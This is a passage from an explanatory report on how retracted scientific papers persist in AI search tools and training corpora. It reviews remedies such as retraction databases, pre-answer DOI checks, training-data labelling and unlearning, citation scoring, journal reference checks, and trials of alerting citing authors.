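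If models merely repeated claims in proportion to their share of the training data, any steady supply of corrections would eventually eliminate a false claim. The rule that models follow therefore matters as much as the number of corrections, and nobody has measured that rule for scientific claims in current models. Krestnikov's results are close to what the majority formula predicts, but they measure how often a model ranked the false answer above the right one, not how often it would write the false answer. When a false rule supplied 60%, 70% and 80% of the corpus, his smallest model ranked the false answer higher in 72%, 85% and 90% of cases, compared with 69%, 84% and 94% under the formula. A model that gave the false answer a 60% probability every time would rank it first in every case but write it only 60% of the time.

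Models that favour the majority can also make a false claim less common. If only 20% of statements repeat the claim, its share falls to 17% after one round and 3% after ten. This may apply to Wakefield's article, since most of the later works citing it documented the retraction.

Most retracted papers are at the other extreme. If corrections were as rare in a corpus as acknowledgements were in Hsiao and Schneider's citing passages (5.4%), *p* would start at 0.946, and favouring the majority would raise it to only 0.956 in one round. Citing passages are only a rough guide to how often a corpus repeats a claim, but with so few corrections, models could add little to the imbalance, and nearly all of it would come from human authors.

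The calculation also assumes that people keep writing corrections at the same rate, but researchers may stop writing about an error once they consider it settled. If the corrections stop while the false claim still makes up more than half of the statements, and models favour the majority claim, the false claim's share starts to rise again.

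## What would stop retracted work from spreading through AI tools?

Most proposed remedies involve checking a paper against a current list of retractions before anyone relies on it. Databases, search tools, AI developers, authors and journals can each do this, and a later check can catch what an earlier one missed. The evidence so far is most encouraging for checks inside search tools and least encouraging for emails to authors who have already cited a retracted paper.

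### Better records in the databases

Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch Database in 2023, updates it every working day and lets any program query it for free, according to Enago. Makers of search tools can therefore no longer blame cost or access for missing retraction data. But Tesseract Academy found 20,458 papers that publishers had marked as retracted in Crossref's records but that were missing from the Retraction Watch Database. Another 1,798 were in the database but not marked as retracted in Crossref's records. A tool that checks both sources will miss fewer retractions.

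Combining lists also produces more false alarms, because the lists include papers that journals corrected or reinstated. Manusights found that 1.4% of recent biomedical papers cited work with a retraction or an expression of concern, rising to 7.1% with corrections included. A tool that treated every notice as a retraction would flag about five times as many papers. To avoid this, the tool needs the type and date of each notice. A single yes-or-no field, like the one Hauschke and Nazarovets found in OpenAlex, can't record either.

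The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a US standards body, has tried to make publishers' notices more consistent. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) recommends that a publisher retracting a paper should:

- add "RETRACTED:" before the title, with a colon so that nobody confuses it with a title such as "Retracted Teeth"
- stamp the PDF and put the date of the retraction on its first page
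- make the notice free to read, and link the notice and the paper to each other
- send the new status, in a form that software can read, to the databases that received the original paper
- consider telling preprint servers and repositories that may hold a copy

Marking a retraction in the paper's title may matter more for AI tools than for people, since Undermind reported a retraction in Tay's tests only when the title included the word. There is little sign that the change affects human readers. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* compared retracted papers with and without "retraction" in the title, and found a median of one later citation in both groups (p = 0.217). With so few citations per paper, the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit.

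The NISO recommendation is voluntary. Staff from Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and Crossref helped to write it, but that doesn't show that their employers follow it. Tesseract Academy's comparison suggests that many records were still incomplete two years later, although some of those retractions may be older than the recommendation. The recommendation also leaves out corrections. It addresses publishers, libraries and digital archives, among others, but not AI developers, though an AI search tool could arguably count as an "aggregator".

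Progress varies among the indexes. An earlier check of 150 retracted papers found that EBSCO's CINAHL database labelled none of them. EBSCO now says that its EBSCOhost platform marks retracted works and that it updates its records daily. OpenAIRE has no retraction field, and it says it refreshes its data monthly (OpenAIRE, 2025). Even if it added the field, a tool relying on it could miss a notice for several weeks.

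Retraction lists don't cover findings that were refuted but never retracted. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan proposes a separate database of failed replications and other null results for AI systems to search. Each record would give the hypothesis, the method, the outcome, the effect size with its confidence interval, and a link to the registered plan. For ego depletion, a tool could then present the 2016 result alongside the 1998 one even if the user asked only about self-control. But someone would have to write the records, and researchers often disagree about whether a replication was a fair test. The database should therefore report the results without declaring a finding refuted.

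### A check before the tool writes its summary

A search tool can look up every paper before the model sees it. Tay recommends most of the following steps to developers:

1. Take the DOI from each paper the search returns, or extract it from an uploaded PDF.
2. Look up the DOI in a current copy of the Retraction Watch Database.
3. Leave out retracted papers by default. If the user needs one, give the model the retraction notice along with the paper.
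4. After the model has written its answer, use ordinary code to mark each citation to a retracted paper.

The last step works even if the model ignores the notice. Many research tools probably already have most of the necessary code, because they use something similar to prevent invented references. In one such design, which Tay describes in a later article, the software labels the retrieved papers R1, R2 and so on, and the model cites them by label. A script then compares each label in the draft with the list of retrieved papers and has the model try again if one doesn't match. The same script could look up each paper's retraction status.

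The best evidence that such checks work comes from Consensus, which cited far fewer retracted papers after it improved its retraction data. In Gracia's test, larger models nearly always chose the corrected version of a law once he had labelled it, which is indirect evidence that models use a notice when they get one. Scopus AI and Clarivate's Web of Science Research Assistant exclude retracted papers. Nobody has tested the full sequence of steps on a large set of obscure retractions.

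Excluding retracted papers would remove some sound work, and a user who already has a retracted paper wouldn't learn that it was retracted. Showing the reason for the retraction would help, but NISO points out that legal restrictions can keep publishers from stating it, so misconduct may have occurred even if the notice doesn't mention it. A reasonable compromise would be to leave retracted papers out of general overviews but show a retracted paper with its notice when a user asks about it by name.

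The check also fails when the software can't identify the paper. When Tay exported references from Undermind and ran them through a checking service, the three worst matches had no DOI. A tool can search by title instead, but preprints and published versions often have different titles. Looking up only the retrieved papers also won't catch a sound review that repeats a retracted finding, as 23 articles did in the omega-3 case. To catch those, the tool would also have to look up the works that each retrieved paper cites.

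### Deleting, labelling or unlearning

AI developers could act earlier, before a model answers from memory, for example by deleting retracted papers from the training corpus. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* shows that finding these papers is feasible. Gracia's search of peS2o produced few wrong matches, and most of those were other versions of the same work, so deleting everything the search found would remove few unrelated papers.

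Deleting retracted papers from the training data would still leave the articles that cite them, few of which mention the retraction. A model could learn the finding from those articles. If the deleted copy was the only text marked "RETRACTED", deletion would also remove the model's only source on the retraction. Its answers about the paper might then rely entirely on what other authors had written about it. That would be enough for a famous case such as Wakefield's article, but what others had written about an obscure trial could be almost entirely favourable.

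Labelling keeps the paper and adds its status. Gracia suggests giving every document a field that links to its correction or retraction notice, so that dataset builders can choose to drop, replace or flag the document. Crossref already publishes these links for retractions. Labelling also suits papers whose results may be sound, because the label can include the reason for the retraction.

A label on the paper may not be enough, however. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents that opened with a warning that they were false, the model still learned the plausible claims in them. Experiments on combining facts suggest that a short passage stating the claim, the paper it came from and the retraction together should be easier to learn from than the word "RETRACTED" alone. Developers could add the same passage to articles that cite the paper, but they would have to match the citations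 before stripping out the reference lists, which are almost entirely missing from peS2o. Nobody has tested any of this with real retracted papers.

Unlearning is further training that makes a finished model stop producing chosen content. One common method adjusts the weights to make the chosen text less likely, the reverse of the usual training goal. Developers usually also train the model on other material to limit damage to its other abilities. Unlearning takes far less computing than training a new model, but it has some of the same problems as deletion. A model that no longer completes sentences from a retracted paper may still reproduce the finding as a review worded it. If unlearning removes the finding entirely, a user who has read about it elsewhere can't get a warning from the model. To test unlearning convincingly, developers would have to ask about the claim in many different wordings,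 and then check that the model still answered correctly about sound research on the same topic.

All three methods go out of date. Journals often take years to retract a paper, so even a perfectly cleaned corpus would contain papers that they had yet to retract. Developers can improve what a model learns, but finding retractions issued after training requires a lookup when the user asks a question.

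Outsiders also need to see what developers have done. Chauhan proposes that journals and conferences require a "training corpus card" with papers written by or with AI. The card would list the sources, the date of the newest material, the share of null results, whether anyone had filtered out retracted papers, and whether AI-written reports could re-enter the system as evidence. A team that built its own research system could fill in the card, but an author who used a commercial chatbot usually could not, because companies seldom publish their training corpora.

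### Scoring tools on retracted citations

Public scores could give companies a reason to add these checks. Chauhan's retraction-aware score, *R*, is 1 minus the share of an answer's supporting citations that point to retracted papers without a warning. If two of 20 supporting citations do this, the score is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9.

A company could also raise the score without improving its tool. Adding 20 sound references to the same answer gives 1 − 2/40 = 0.95, although the reader still sees both retracted papers. Chauhan counts only citations that support a claim, which prevents padding with irrelevant references but not with relevant ones. An answer with no citations scores 1, even if it repeats a retracted finding. Reporting the share of answers that cite at least one unflagged retracted paper would avoid the padding problem, but it would still miss retracted findings repeated without a citation.

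Chauhan notes that a program can calculate the score from Retraction Watch and Crossref data. A program can check a paper's status this way, but a person or a model still has to read the answer to judge whether it uses the paper as support. The score also treats a paper retracted over authorship the same as one with invented data. Chauhan suggests that a stronger test could distinguish citations that rely on a retracted paper from those that mention it as history or warn against using it. *Dead Science Walking* proposes the score but does not rate any products with it.

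### Checks by authors and journals

Reference managers such as Zotero, which uses data from Retraction Watch, can automatically warn authors about retracted sources. University of Cincinnati Libraries' *Tips to filter out retracted articles from systematic reviews* describes a method by Caitlin Bakker and colleagues that combines Zotero with the browser extension LibKey Nomad and the study-screening program Covidence. Automatic alerts suit long projects because, as TUHH notes, many researchers can't recheck every source each day.

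These warnings help only if the reference is in the library, so an author who pastes a reference from a chatbot straight into a manuscript won't see them. Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% copied BibTeX references without checking them.

Journals can check the whole reference list when a manuscript arrives. Edifix, a commercial reference checker, looks up references in the Retraction Watch Database. Inera says in *Introducing enhanced retraction detection, including matching against the Retraction Watch database* that it licensed the database because publishers reported retractions to PubMed and Crossref inconsistently. Such checks are cheap, but one run only at submission misses later retractions.

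Enago illustrated the problem with 152 papers that journals retracted in June 2025 for serious faults such as fabricated data. Forty-six of them were cited a total of 204 times after they were retracted, with a median delay of 148 days. In one set of journals that Enago cites, the median time was 163 days from submission to acceptance and another 23 days until the paper appeared in PubMed. If a typical citing paper followed that schedule, it was submitted about 38 days before the retraction and accepted about 125 days after it. Checking its references would therefore have caught the retraction at acceptance but not at submission.

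The figure of 148 days is probably too low for post-retraction citations in general, because Enago published the analysis only 14 months after the retractions. Thornhill's median over a much longer period was 614 days. Most authors who cite a retracted paper that late submit their manuscripts after the retraction, so a check at submission would catch most of these citations. A second check at acceptance would catch many of the rest. Enago also recommends a check at revision, and argues that publishers should let authors remove a retracted source between acceptance and publication.

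### Penalties for unverifiable references

The newest rules target invented references, not references to retracted papers. In 2026 arXiv announced that authors may face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check text from a language model. Such evidence includes invented references and a chatbot's comments left in the manuscript. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept any further paper before the author can post it on arXiv. Tay reports that Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's computer science section, set out the policy on X and in an interview with *Nature*, not on a formal page of the arXiv site.

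Some publishers already retract work over its references. Tay mentions a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted after it could not verify 25 of the 46 references, and an article in which 12 of the 14 references reportedly did not exist.

Citing a retracted paper wouldn't break a rule against invented references, because the paper exists. Such a rule could still help indirectly, since an author who opens each source to confirm it exists may see a retraction label on the page. But authors who check only that a DOI works can follow the rule without learning that the paper was retracted. It is too early to know whether the threat of a ban changes what authors do.

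### AI as a reference checker

AI can also help to find bad references if a database supplies the facts. Language models read untidy bibliographies well, and Topaz's team used AI to separate invented references from informally abbreviated titles, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Metze's test of chatbots and the HALLMARK benchmark showed that language models assess references poorly from memory.

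Checkers that use databases make mistakes too. Tay ran 100 references from Consensus and Undermind through one service, Scholar Sidekick. It matched 93 with confidence and marked seven as especially suspicious, but all seven were real works with missing DOIs, altered titles or similar faults. The test was small and informal, and references from other sources may have more or fewer faults.

A false-alarm rate of 7% would overwhelm an editor, because fabricated references are rare. Zhao and colleagues estimated that they made up about 0.27% of references in PubMed Central in August 2025. Among 10,000 references, a checker that caught every fabricated one would flag those 27 and about 700 genuine ones, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct. Ranking manuscripts by risk works better. Of the 100 publications that Grounded AI's software ranked as riskiest, 65 contained apparently nonexistent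 references. An editor can use such a ranking to decide what to check by hand, but not to reject a paper automatically.

Some newer tools check whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. SemanticCite, for example, compares a claim with the source's full text and classifies the claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or uncertain. This could catch a summary that overstates a trial but would miss a refuted finding, because Bem's paper does support the claim that people can sense the future.

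### Correcting papers that are already published

In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre tested one possible remedy, which is to email authors who have cited a retracted paper. They randomly assigned 7,958 retracted papers to a group whose citing authors received an email and 7,963 to a group whose citing authors did not. A program called RetractoBot sent 246,749 emails in early 2024. Over a year of follow-up, the two groups of papers gained new citations at almost the same rate (difference −0.007, confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041).

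Of the 15,667 email recipients who answered a survey question, 80.6% had been unaware of any of the retractions before the email. But the emails went to people who had already cited the retracted paper, and many new citations probably come from people who hadn't. The trial is therefore strong evidence that such emails don't reduce a paper's total citations, but weaker evidence about how the recipients behaved. It also didn't measure whether they corrected their published articles.

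A smaller trial, *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, did look at corrections. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues contacted authors, and in some cases the journal's editor, about 86 reviews and guidelines that cited retracted trials. They had judged that about half of these would probably reach different findings without those trials. Writing to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%, but a year later only nine publications had been corrected. Avenell and colleagues concluded that journals should mark affected publications until the authors have resolved the problem.

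Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews on health, adopted a similar approach in 2026. It uses Retraction Watch data to tag retracted trials in its database, then looks for reviews that include those trials in their analyses. Just under 1% of its 9,500 reviews do, according to Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them* (2026). Cochrane immediately adds a note to each affected review and asks its authors to assess how much the retracted trials affect the findings. In a pilot on a fertility review with four retracted studies, the authors found that removing them would not change the overall findings.

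Cochrane tells authors to ignore the reason for a retraction, because publishers may leave some reasons out of the notice. This treats a sound trial with an ethics problem the same as a fraudulent one, but the assessment shows whether either affects the conclusion. Cochrane has not set a threshold for retracting a review. Some of the people it consulted thought retraction was justified if 15% of a review's data came from retracted studies, while others wanted more than 50% or thought retraction would rarely be right. For doubtful trials that no journal has retracted, Cochrane recommends INSPECT-SR, a tool for assessing whether a trial is trustworthy.

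The system covers only Cochrane's own reviews. Retraction Watch mentions a study of reviews that included retracted trials, and only 17% of those reviews were from Cochrane. A search tool that retrieves one of the other reviews may find no note about the retracted trial to pass on, even if it checks the review's DOI correctly.
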